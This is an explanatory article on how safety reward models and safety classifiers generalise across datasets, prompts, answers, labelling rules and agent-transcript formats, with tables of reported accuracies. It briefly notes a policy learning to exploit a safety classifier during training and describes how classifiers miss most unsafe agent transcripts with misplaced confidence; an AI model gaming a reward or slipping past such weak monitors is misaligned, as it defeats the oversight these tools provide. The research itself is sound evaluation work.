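# How well safety reward models generalise beyond their training data, and when in-domain preference data matters more than volume

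## What a safety reward model is and what "in-domain" means

A safety reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that represents how safe the answer is. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a score, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did at Meta in *LLAMA 2*. The wider term "reward model" also covers models whose scores represent helpfulness or general quality.

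Such scores are useful because people cannot read every answer that a chatbot produces while developers train and test it. Tens of thousands of judgements are enough to train a reward model, which can then score as many answers as the available computing power allows. But the scores are useful only if they stay accurate on prompts and answers that were not in the training data. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to decide whether to buy more judgements of any kind, or fewer judgements on answers like those the reward model will score.

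### Learning from pairs

Safety reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is safer. The labels come from people or from another language model, and those from a model are called AI feedback.

The standard way to turn such labels into a score rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. In the form that Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give, the probability that the first of two answers is the preferred one is σ(r(x, first) − r(x, second)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 0.5, and large positive numbers come close to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which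 amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, safer) − r(x, less safe))

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car. One answer declines and suggests ringing the neighbour, and the other explains how to force the lock. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability of the correct label is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the safer answer's score up and the other's down. The strength of this push is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is nearly three times as strong when the pair is wrongly ordered.

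The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so training on pairs doesn't set a threshold above which an answer counts as safe.

The labels are also relative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and it classified the preferred answer as unsafe in 82.2% of them. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the preferred answer helps. A reward model trained on such data can rank answers well and still give a harmful answer a high score.

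### Labelling answers one at a time

The alternative is pointwise training, in which each answer is labelled safe or unsafe on its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, had each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under fixed guidelines, and trained the safety reward model to tell the two apart. For helpfulness, it used pairs of answers instead. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the two answers in each pair four times in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs in which the average verdict was clear enough.

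The usual loss for pointwise labels is −log σ(r) when the answer is safe and −log(1 − σ(r)) when it is unsafe. In the locked-car example, the refusal scores 1.5 and has a loss of 0.20. The lock-forcing answer scores 0.5 and has a loss of 0.97, because a score above zero classifies it as safe. The pairwise loss for these two scores was fairly low, since their order was right. Pointwise training would keep lowering the second score until it was clearly negative.

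Pointwise labels lose differences of degree. A curt refusal and a careful, useful redirection are both labelled "safe", so a reward model trained only on that label isn't taught to score one above the other. Some datasets support both pairwise and pointwise training. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, also includes severity levels from 0 to 3 for single answers, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) groups these levels into two classes to use as pointwise labels. A reward model trained this way differs little from a safety classifier, which labels text safe or unsafe, and developers also use classifiers as a source of reward.

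### Uses of the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a chatbot write several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Touvron and colleagues also fine-tuned their chatbot on the answers selected this way.

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *GD$^2$PO* (2026), a method for balancing several rewards at once, takes its safety score from a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, while the policy trains on prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used its safety classifier to score answers when training a small model, Qwen3-4B. Because the policy could learn to exploit that classifier, the team used two other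 models for the final safety evaluation.

A score can also filter training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* filtered its data in a similar way, but used GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, as the judge. The filter kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which reduced 92,840 pairs from two datasets to 10,931.

Researchers can also use a reward model to evaluate other models. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained one to score six open-source chatbots over five rounds of hostile questioning, because having people label every reply was impractical.

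Selection only requires ranking the answers to one prompt correctly, which the pairwise loss trains the model to do. Filtering by a threshold requires scores that are comparable across prompts. The pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking every chatbot the same opening questions, though the conversations diverge after the first round.

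### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, and it does not show whether scores are comparable between prompts.

Some newer tests ask the reward model to pick the best answer from a larger set instead of a pair, which lowers scores even when the data is familiar. Le and colleagues tested one reward model both ways on UltraFeedback, the helpfulness dataset that had supplied its training data. It scored 76.4% on pairs and 53.6% when choosing the best of four answers, where guessing would score 25%. Leading models also score 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark made mostly of unseen prompts, than on the original RewardBench. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless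 Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes the older benchmark as binary pairs and the newer one as best-of-N selection with harder comparisons, so the drop reflects changes in both the material and the task.

### Three public safety datasets

Anthropic Harmless is the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and tried to draw out harmful replies. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, leaving the other as the safer answer for training. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the full dataset, reports that more than 200 models were trained on it.

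PKU-SafeRLHF consists of single questions, each with two answers written by Llama-family models, sorted into 19 categories of harm. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 83,400 entries, labelled by 28 people with help from GPT-4. Other studies use the same name for datasets of about 27,000 to over 300,000 pairs, depending on release and filtering, so the name alone does not identify the training data.

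RAIL is named after the company Responsible AI Labs, and its preference labels are based on several responsible-AI criteria. *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria in the company's framework, only one of which is safety in the narrow sense. The others are fairness, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact.

Le and colleagues measured the versions they used as follows, with lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words):

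| Dataset | Training pairs | Mean prompt length | Mean length of preferred answer | Preferred answer is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The last column shows that the preferred answer is more often the shorter one in all three datasets, presumably because refusals are brief. This affects how to interpret accuracy figures. Ties aside, a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score about 66% on RAIL without assessing safety. Length is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being the reason for it. In the same study's three helpfulness datasets, the preferred answer is instead the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs.

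### Prompts, answers and labelling rules

Researchers often treat a dataset as a "domain" and call everything outside it "out-of-domain". That hides at least three things which can change separately.

The prompts can differ from those in the training data. A reward model trained on blunt requests may have to score replies to a role play with the same aim. In one test question from Zhang and colleagues, the user casts the chatbot as a marketer and asks how enticing it would be to buy data from shady brokers.

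The answers can change while the prompts stay the same, because different models fail in different ways. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Alpaca, a chatbot with no safety training, tended to give unsafe answers without any warning, whereas the partly trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta often flagged the problem but sometimes supplied the content anyway. If warnings appeared only in the safe answers of the training data, a reward model could learn to associate warnings with safety and overrate answers that warn and then comply. Answer length can also change drastically. Preferred answers in Anthropic Harmless average 38 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning examples for general questions average about 1,420. Reinforcement learning itself also shifts the policy's answers as training goes on.

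Labelling rules can differ even when the prompt and response are identical. DeepSeek judges harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes before its final answer. If the reasoning works through the steps of a poisoning but the final answer declines to help, the response is unsafe under DeepSeek's rule and safe under a rule that covers only the final answer. A reward model trained under the second rule would score this response wrongly under DeepSeek's rule, even if it had been trained on similar text.

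Moving from one public dataset to another usually changes the prompts, the sources of answers and the labelling policy. Le and colleagues acknowledge that all three vary together in their own tests, so a loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to any single factor.

### Two senses of "in-domain"

"In-domain" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can describe a test set that resembles the training data. Touvron and colleagues mean roughly this when they observe that their safety and helpfulness reward models each did best "on their own domain". It can also describe training data that resemble the cases the reward model will score. Zhang and colleagues use it this way when they add 20,034 "in-domain" pairs, built from open-source chatbots' answers, to a training set drawn from public data.

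Each use of "in-domain" involves a different comparison. A(S, T) is the pairwise accuracy of a reward model trained on a source S and tested on pairs from a target T. The first comparison is between A(S, S) and A(S, T), which evaluates one reward model on two test sets. The second is between A(T, T) and A(S, T), which evaluates two reward models on the same test set. Only the second measures how much accuracy on T would improve from training on data from T instead of S.

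Suppose a reward model scores 75% on held-out pairs from the source of its training data and 65% on pairs from the target. The score may drop because the target is unfamiliar, or because its pairs are closer calls that any reward model would get wrong more often. A second reward model trained on target pairs might score 66% on the target, a gain of one point from the extra data, or 80%, a gain of fifteen. We can't predict which from the ten-point drop alone.

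Zhang and colleagues switch from the first sense to the second within two sentences. They cite Touvron and colleagues' finding that reward models do better in-domain than out of it to justify adding in-domain pairs to their own training set. This is plausible, but the finding concerns the first sense, and the decision needed evidence about the second. Le and colleagues do calculate the second quantity, A(T, T) − A(S, T), which is the difference in accuracy between a reward model trained directly on the target and a transferred one. This takes more work than the first comparison, which needs only another test set, because someone has to collect labelled pairs from the target and train another reward model on them.

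## Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar safety data

### Meta's two reward models for Llama 2

The claim that reward models lose accuracy outside their own domain is usually based on the safety and helpfulness reward models that Meta trained for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chatbots. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, then tested both reward models on the safety pairs and the helpfulness pairs, so their accuracy can be compared on the same data.

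Meta also tested three outside systems. Open Assistant and SteamSHP-XL are public reward models, while Meta asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| System | Meta safety test | Meta helpfulness test | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Safety model | 64.5 | 56.2 | 74.7 |
| Meta's Helpfulness model | 62.8 | 63.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.1 | 58.6 | – |
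| Open Assistant | 53.4 | 53.8 | 68.4 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 43.8 | 52.8 | 34.2 |

Meta's Helpfulness model beat its Safety model by 7.0 points on the helpfulness test but trailed it by only 1.7 points on the safety test.

The safety lead was larger on clear cases. When annotators had rated the preferred answer "significantly better", the Safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the Helpfulness model 89.9%. The lead shrank as the two answers became harder to tell apart:

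| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 | 4.4 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 | 3.1 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 | 1.9 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 | 0.8 |

More than half of the test pairs must fall into the two categories with the weakest preferences, because the Safety model's four scores average only 64.5%. These close pairs reduce the overall difference between the Safety and Helpfulness models to 1.7 points. On the clear pairs, the Helpfulness model made nearly twice as many mistakes as the Safety model (10.1% against 5.7%), and Meta considered accuracy on such pairs the most important for improving the chatbot.

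These results do not isolate the effect of familiarity. The Helpfulness model's training data included some of Meta's safety comparisons, so the safety test was not wholly new to it. A reward model trained without safety data might have scored well below 62.8%. The two models also learned from labels based on different criteria. Meta suggested that each model did best on its own test because helpfulness and safety can conflict, an explanation that would apply even if the prompts and answers were equally familiar to both models.

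The outside systems are even harder to compare. Open Assistant's reward model is built on DeBERTa V3 Large, which has about 300 million parameters, while Meta started from its own chatbots, which are many times larger. GPT-4 was not trained on Meta's labels. The Safety model's leads of 6.4 points over GPT-4 and 11.1 over Open Assistant therefore reflect size and method as well as data.

SteamSHP-XL's accuracy on Anthropic Harmless was 34.2%, far below chance. It gave the more harmful reply the higher score in about two of every three pairs. Its accuracy was 75.7% on Stanford Human Preferences, a general preference dataset, so a reward model that works well for one kind of preference can do worse than chance on safety.

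Test sets also differ a lot in difficulty. Meta's Safety model trained on both Meta's safety data and Anthropic Harmless, but scored 64.5% on Meta's safety test set and 74.7% on Anthropic's. This ten-point difference is about six times the difference between the two Meta models on Meta's safety test set.

### Three safety datasets tested against one another

Le and colleagues published a better test in May 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into reward models, each trained on only one of three datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF or RAIL), using that dataset's own labels and the same training settings. They then tested every reward model on all three datasets. Their study was mainly about how well larger models learn from labels produced by smaller ones, and they used these reward models as reference points.

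The results below are pairwise accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs. Bold marks the in-domain result, where the training and test data come from the same dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.54** | 92.64 | 90.24 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88 | **89.28** | 81.19 |
| RAIL | 70.23 | 96.48 | **91.06** |

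Each column compares three reward models on the same pairs. On Anthropic Harmless, the in-domain model was the most accurate, by 2.3 percentage points over the RAIL model and 7.7 over the PKU model. The in-domain model was also the most accurate on RAIL, but its lead over the Anthropic model was only 0.8 points, or about eight of the 973 test pairs, which is too few to mean much.

On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own data was the least accurate. It got about 131 of the 1,222 test pairs wrong, while the RAIL model got about 43 wrong with less than a third as much training data.

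The test sets differ in difficulty, so comparing one model's scores along a row is misleading. The Anthropic-trained model scored 18 to 20 points higher on the two unfamiliar datasets than on its own, but all three models did poorly on Anthropic Harmless. The PKU-trained model dropped 24 points on Anthropic Harmless, and in-domain training would have recovered only 7.7 of them.

Le and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The next table shows the in-domain model's accuracy minus each transferred model's accuracy on the same test. A positive number is the accuracy lost by training on the other dataset, and a negative number means that training on the other dataset gave higher accuracy.

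| Training data and test data | Llama loss | Qwen loss |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, tested on Anthropic Harmless | 7.66 | 8.19 |
| RAIL, tested on Anthropic Harmless | 2.31 | 3.14 |
| Anthropic Harmless, tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.36 | −5.16 |
| RAIL, tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | −7.20 | −7.29 |
| Anthropic Harmless, tested on RAIL | 0.82 | 4.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, tested on RAIL | 9.87 | 10.48 |

In both model families, in-domain training gave higher accuracy on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL but lower accuracy on PKU. The one notable difference is that Qwen's accuracy dropped 4.5 points from Anthropic Harmless to RAIL, while Llama's barely dropped.

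The PKU-trained model came last on all three tests in both families. PKU therefore looks like a weak training set in general, at least in the version that Le and colleagues used. Some weakness in the dataset seems to have outweighed the benefit of being in-domain.

The result doesn't seem to depend on one training method. Le and colleagues also trained Llama models on PKU pairs, using labels from a smaller model instead of the dataset's own. Depending on the method, these models scored between 90.83% and 93.86% on the PKU test, higher than the 89.28% reached with the original labels but lower than the RAIL model's 96.48%. A larger sample might still help, because the 26,874 comparisons in Le and colleagues' training set contain at most about 54,000 question-answer pairs, while the full dataset that Ji, Hong and colleagues describe in *PKU-SafeRLHF* has 265,000.

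The choice of dataset could also matter more than the size of the model. The study included a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on half of each dataset with the original labels. When trained on RAIL, it scored 93.62% on PKU, more than four points above the 8-billion-parameter model trained on PKU. When trained on Anthropic Harmless, it scored 70.02% on that dataset's test, about level with the larger model trained on RAIL and five points above the one trained on PKU.

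### What the average gap hides

Le and colleagues report that changing datasets lowers accuracy by 5.22 points on average. This average covers 24 transfers, half of which involve helpfulness datasets. Separate averages calculated from their accuracy table are about 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for safety.

The average safety loss is only 2.0 points because large losses and gains cancel out. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points in the eight transfers to Anthropic Harmless or RAIL, but raised it by an average of 5.8 in the four transfers to PKU. Single transfers ranged from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 7.3, so the overall average is a poor guide to what a developer should expect. For helpfulness, the in-domain model was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, so the strongest evidence in this study for the value of in-domain data comes from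 outside safety.

Changing datasets caused a larger loss than using labels from a smaller model. Under ordinary training, replacing the original labels with the smaller model's labels added 1.15 points to the average loss across all 24 transfers. A variant that limits how far the larger model's internal representations move during training reduced this extra loss to 0.23 points, but the 5.22-point loss from changing datasets remained.

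Pairwise accuracy may also understate the practical loss. Le and colleagues checked this for helpfulness, using models trained on a smaller model's labels. On UltraFeedback's tests, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 76.4% on pairs and 53.6% on sets of four answers, while the model trained on HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, scored 69.6% and 45.2%. The difference between the models therefore grew from 6.8 to 8.4 points. There is no matching result for the safety datasets.

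It is also unclear how much RAIL and Anthropic Harmless differ. Their prompts and preferred answers have similar average lengths, unlike PKU's, and reward models trained on one lost relatively little accuracy when tested on the other. If RAIL reused Anthropic's prompts, those models were tested on new answers or labels but familiar prompts.

The paper that Le and colleagues cite for RAIL doesn't establish whether Anthropic's prompts were reused. In it, Verma and colleagues take 3,307 values, such as "clarity" and "professionalism", that Anthropic had identified in about 308,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude, and assign them to their company's eight criteria. The paper describes no preference pairs. Because reuse remains possible, the small losses between these two datasets are weak evidence about transfer to entirely new prompts.

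### Safety classifiers on new datasets and topics

Researchers have tested safety classifiers on a wider range of changes than they have reward models. The classifier evidence is less direct because many classifiers assess only the user's prompt, not an answer. Their results also depend on a cut-off between safe and unsafe.

The usual measure is the F1 score for unsafe texts. It combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), and papers often multiply the result by 100. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean 80% of the labels are correct, and a drop in F1 is not directly comparable with a drop in pairwise accuracy.

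Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small prompt classifier called LEG that also marks the words behind its decision. They trained it separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three, much as Le and colleagues did with reward models. These are the F1 scores for the largest version, which has 304 million parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
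|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | **87.54** | 79.04 | 69.98 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.59 | **87.74** | 61.67 |
| ToxicChat | 78.03 | 67.52 | **78.58** |

Here in-domain training won on every test, by between 6 and 20 points. No dataset behaved like PKU.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from prompts that the datasets share. Islam and Surdeanu compared the words in each test prompt with those in every training prompt. They found that 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts had at least 90% word overlap with a WildGuardMix training prompt, ignoring common words. This pairing also had the smallest loss in the table, 6 points. The pairing of ToxicChat with the WildGuardMix test set had the least overlap and the largest loss, 20 points. Overlap and loss are less closely related in the other four pairings, so word overlap can explain only part of the variation in loss.

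The cut-off can also distort these comparisons. A smaller version of LEG, trained and tested on ToxicChat, flagged 89.5% of the unsafe prompts, but only 54.1% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, giving an F1 score of about 67. Choosing a better cut-off on separate ToxicChat data raised F1 to 75 with no further training. A low F1 score on a new dataset may therefore mean that the cut-off is wrong, even if the classifier still ranks prompts fairly well.

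Islam and Surdeanu also ran a narrower test in which only the topic was new. They picked four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, removed every training example on those topics and retrained the 86-million-parameter version. F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence, but it fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations.

Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright result "still reasonable", but the classifier may have missed more than half of the unsafe copyright prompts. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts. If the copyright test contained only unsafe prompts, precision would be perfect, and the drop in F1 would mean that the classifier caught about 45% of them instead of 77%.

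The good result for disinformation may also be due to closely related examples that remained in training, since WildGuardMix has a separate topic for material harm caused by misinformation, which was not among the four removed. Copyright has no obviously similar topic. The results fit the idea that a classifier copes with a new topic when its training data contains something similar, though four topics are too few to establish a rule. The test also kept WildGuardMix's labelling rules and general style, which would usually change in another dataset.

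Results on public datasets can also overstate how well a classifier performs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that nine classifiers all scored lower on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The new prompts also differed in kind, so their novelty may not explain the whole drop.

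### Safety classifiers on agent transcripts

Accuracy falls most when the format changes. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on ATBench, a set of transcripts in which AI agents carry out long tasks with software tools. The classifier has to judge the whole transcript, including the agent's actions and the tools' results, because a harmless-looking request can lead to an unsafe action many steps later.

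The starting point was Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Its F1 scores ranged from 65.5 to 86.0 on eight tests of ordinary prompts and answers, but it scored only 9.83 on ATBench. If at least half of its warnings on ATBench were correct, that score means it flagged only about one in twenty unsafe transcripts. Two larger classifiers scored lower, with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard at 8.28 and Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B at 7.30.

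The classifier's confidence was of little use in detecting the problem. Pham and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average difference between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. For the small Qwen3Guard model, this error was between 2 and 9 points on the eight ordinary tests but 49 points on ATBench. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer could therefore miss many mistakes.

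Training on a fairly small amount of data in new formats recovered much of the lost performance. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, single-agent transcripts and multi-agent transcripts. The training set had about 8,500 examples, including the original prompts and answers. The resulting classifier, UniGuard-0.6B, scored 66.40 on ATBench, and its average on the eight ordinary tests fell by only 0.35 points.

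Ordinary training on the rewritten cases accounts for roughly two thirds of UniGuard's improvement on ATBench. The rest comes from two additions to the training, which reward similar internal representations for different versions of the same case and penalise misplaced confidence. Without these additions, the score was 46.67.

The training transcripts were much closer to ATBench than single prompts and answers were, though not strictly in-domain, because ATBench records agents' actions in a different format. AgentDoG-4B, a larger classifier designed for agent transcripts, did slightly better, scoring 71.10. But specialised training could also generalise poorly. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.59 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model can tell if an agent has broken a written policy, and only 7.05 on ATBench.

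Pham and colleagues claim that UniGuard can handle new formats, but they make no such claim about new safety topics. Its training transcripts are also synthetic, so they may be simpler than those of real agents.

In another experiment, Pham and colleagues created examples from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, which were clearly in-domain for that test, and added them to UniGuard's training data. The F1 score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on the PolicyGuardBench test, but by less than half a point on ATBench and on DynaBench, another test with written policies.

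## Which change hurts most: prompts, answers or labelling rules

Unlike swaps between public safety datasets, some experiments change only the prompts, the answers or the labelling rules and hold the rest fixed. None of them covers all three on a single safety reward model, and several do not involve safety at all. Still, they suggest that unfamiliar answers reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do, and that a new labelling rule can do more damage than either, because it can make a previously correct ranking wrong.

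### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

The most direct comparison of prompts and answers comes from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), which tested Open Assistant's small reward model. The model's training data included Summarize From Feedback, a dataset in which people picked the better of two summaries. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the test prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages. All figures are percentages.

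| Translated part | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompts only | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| Answers only | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the answers cost 6.6 points, more than three times the 2.0 points for translating the prompts.

Pairwise comparison may partly explain why strange prompts hurt accuracy less than strange answers. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so if a strange prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. The effects of strange answers may not cancel in this way. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing frequency. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model must have ranked many of the summaries while making little use of the text they summarised.

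Translating the answers lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72% to 66% but may have barely changed its confidence, which is the probability it derives from the difference between two scores. If all the calibration error in the table was overconfidence, average confidence was about 87% on the original pairs and 86% on the pairs with translated answers.

The random-word test gave a similar result when the answers were lightly scrambled. When they were heavily scrambled, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on normal text. The riskiest answers are therefore those that look familiar enough to get a confident score but differ enough to make it unreliable. A new chatbot's answers probably fit this description more often than random words do.

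LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar material from the scores alone. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated answers, their method would identify the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With translated prompts, it would do so 63% of the time. Neither rate is high enough for reliable detection.

These results come from one small model and one task. Machine translation errors may have blurred the differences between good and bad summaries, so they could account for some of the 6.6-point loss. Prompts probably matter more for safety than for summarisation. A reader can often spot a clumsy summary without seeing the original, but whether "take two every four hours" is safe advice depends on which drug the prompt asked about.

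Sensitivity to wording also depends on how a reward model computes its score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An explicit reward model has a final layer that outputs a score, like the safety reward models described so far. An implicit reward model has no such layer and uses this score instead:

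β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it produces an implicit reward model as a by-product. The implicit reward for answer y to prompt x is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model writes y in response to x, π_ref(y|x) is usually the same probability before DPO training, and β is a constant.

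Razin and colleagues trained both designs on the helpfulness dataset UltraFeedback. The explicit models did better when the test answers were paraphrases or translations. On maths and code, where the subject changed too, the implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit score's dependence on exact words. Training can raise one answer's score while leaving a paraphrase's score unchanged, or even lowering it.

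### Shortcuts in the answers

Answers also contain many of the shortcuts that a reward model can learn. In July 2026, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which features help a reward model on new pairs and which pairs it has to memorise. They used a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = P(correct, pair in training) − P(correct, pair held out)

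Suppose reward models rank a pair correctly with probability 0.9 when they have trained on it and 0.3 when they have not. The difference of 0.6 means they mostly memorised this pair. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, they could rank it using what they learned from other pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues estimated both probabilities by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each pair was included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each person's pairs together, so held-out pairs always came from people whose preferences the reward model had not seen. They described each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and measured how well differences in these features predicted the two probabilities.

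This analysis used two general preference datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models. Community has about 137,000 pairs, all with answers from a single model.

In PRISM, which chatbot wrote the answer was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to favour the styles of particular chatbots, broadly the most popular ones. On held-out pairs, accuracy dropped sharply when a person preferred the answer from a usually unpopular chatbot. The reward models got such pairs right mainly by memorising them.

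Similarly, the reward models generalised well to pairs whose preferred answer was longer or more complex, but had to memorise pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. They also generalised to preferred answers that complied with the request, but had to memorise preferred refusals. The result for refusals matters for safety, where refusing is often right, because a reward model trained on general preferences may score an unfamiliar refusal too low.

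The preferred answers in safety data are short, which can teach a reward model to favour brief refusals. If a dataset takes most of its safe answers from one chatbot and most of its unsafe ones from another, the reward model can also learn to tell the chatbots apart. This doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where all the answers come from one policy.

Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test safety data, and their results show associations, which don't prove that these features caused the scores. They also trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy was highest after one. Extra passes encourage memorisation, so ordinary training may produce less of it. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

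The training labels can also fit several rules at once, so they don't determine which one the reward model learns. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 pairs of source and target datasets. Their main reward model used LLaMA-30B, an early open language model, and was meant to pick the answer that better followed an instruction.

Some large changes of subject did little harm. A reward model trained on Python programming reached 84% accuracy on US history questions. But accuracy often collapsed on targets that Clymer and colleagues designed so that following the instruction conflicted with some other plausible rule. The last column below gives the accuracy they reached by training on up to 650 examples from the target, or from a version of it without misleading cues.

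| Source | Target | Trained on source (%) | Trained on target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles | Questions that invite human-like reasoning errors | 13.2 | 100.0 |
| Python programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Python programming | TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 94.4 | 96.8 |

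In the second row, training on target data would add 53 points. The programming examples reward both following instructions and giving correct answers. These two rules conflict only when someone asks for a wrong answer, and in those cases the reward model tended to choose the correct answer.

Clymer and colleagues also found that the trained reward models favoured text that a language model can predict well. They chose the more predictable answer on 70% of target examples and the correct answer on only 66%. It is unclear why. If the reward models had learned this preference from their training data, it should have been strongest where the more predictable answer was most often correct, but the correlation was only 0.2.

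Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject, but on average they did no better on targets designed to expose a wrong rule. Replacing six of the 650 training examples with target examples could help much more, and completely changed the result in most of the cases tested. A learned preference for short answers was harder to remove. After training on data in which the preferred answer was always shorter, the reward model still favoured short answers when 10% of its examples showed the opposite.

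### New labelling rules

An ordinary reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it gives the same score under any labelling rule. If a new rule reverses the preferred answer in some pairs, the model's ranking of those pairs stays the same, however well it handles unfamiliar wording.

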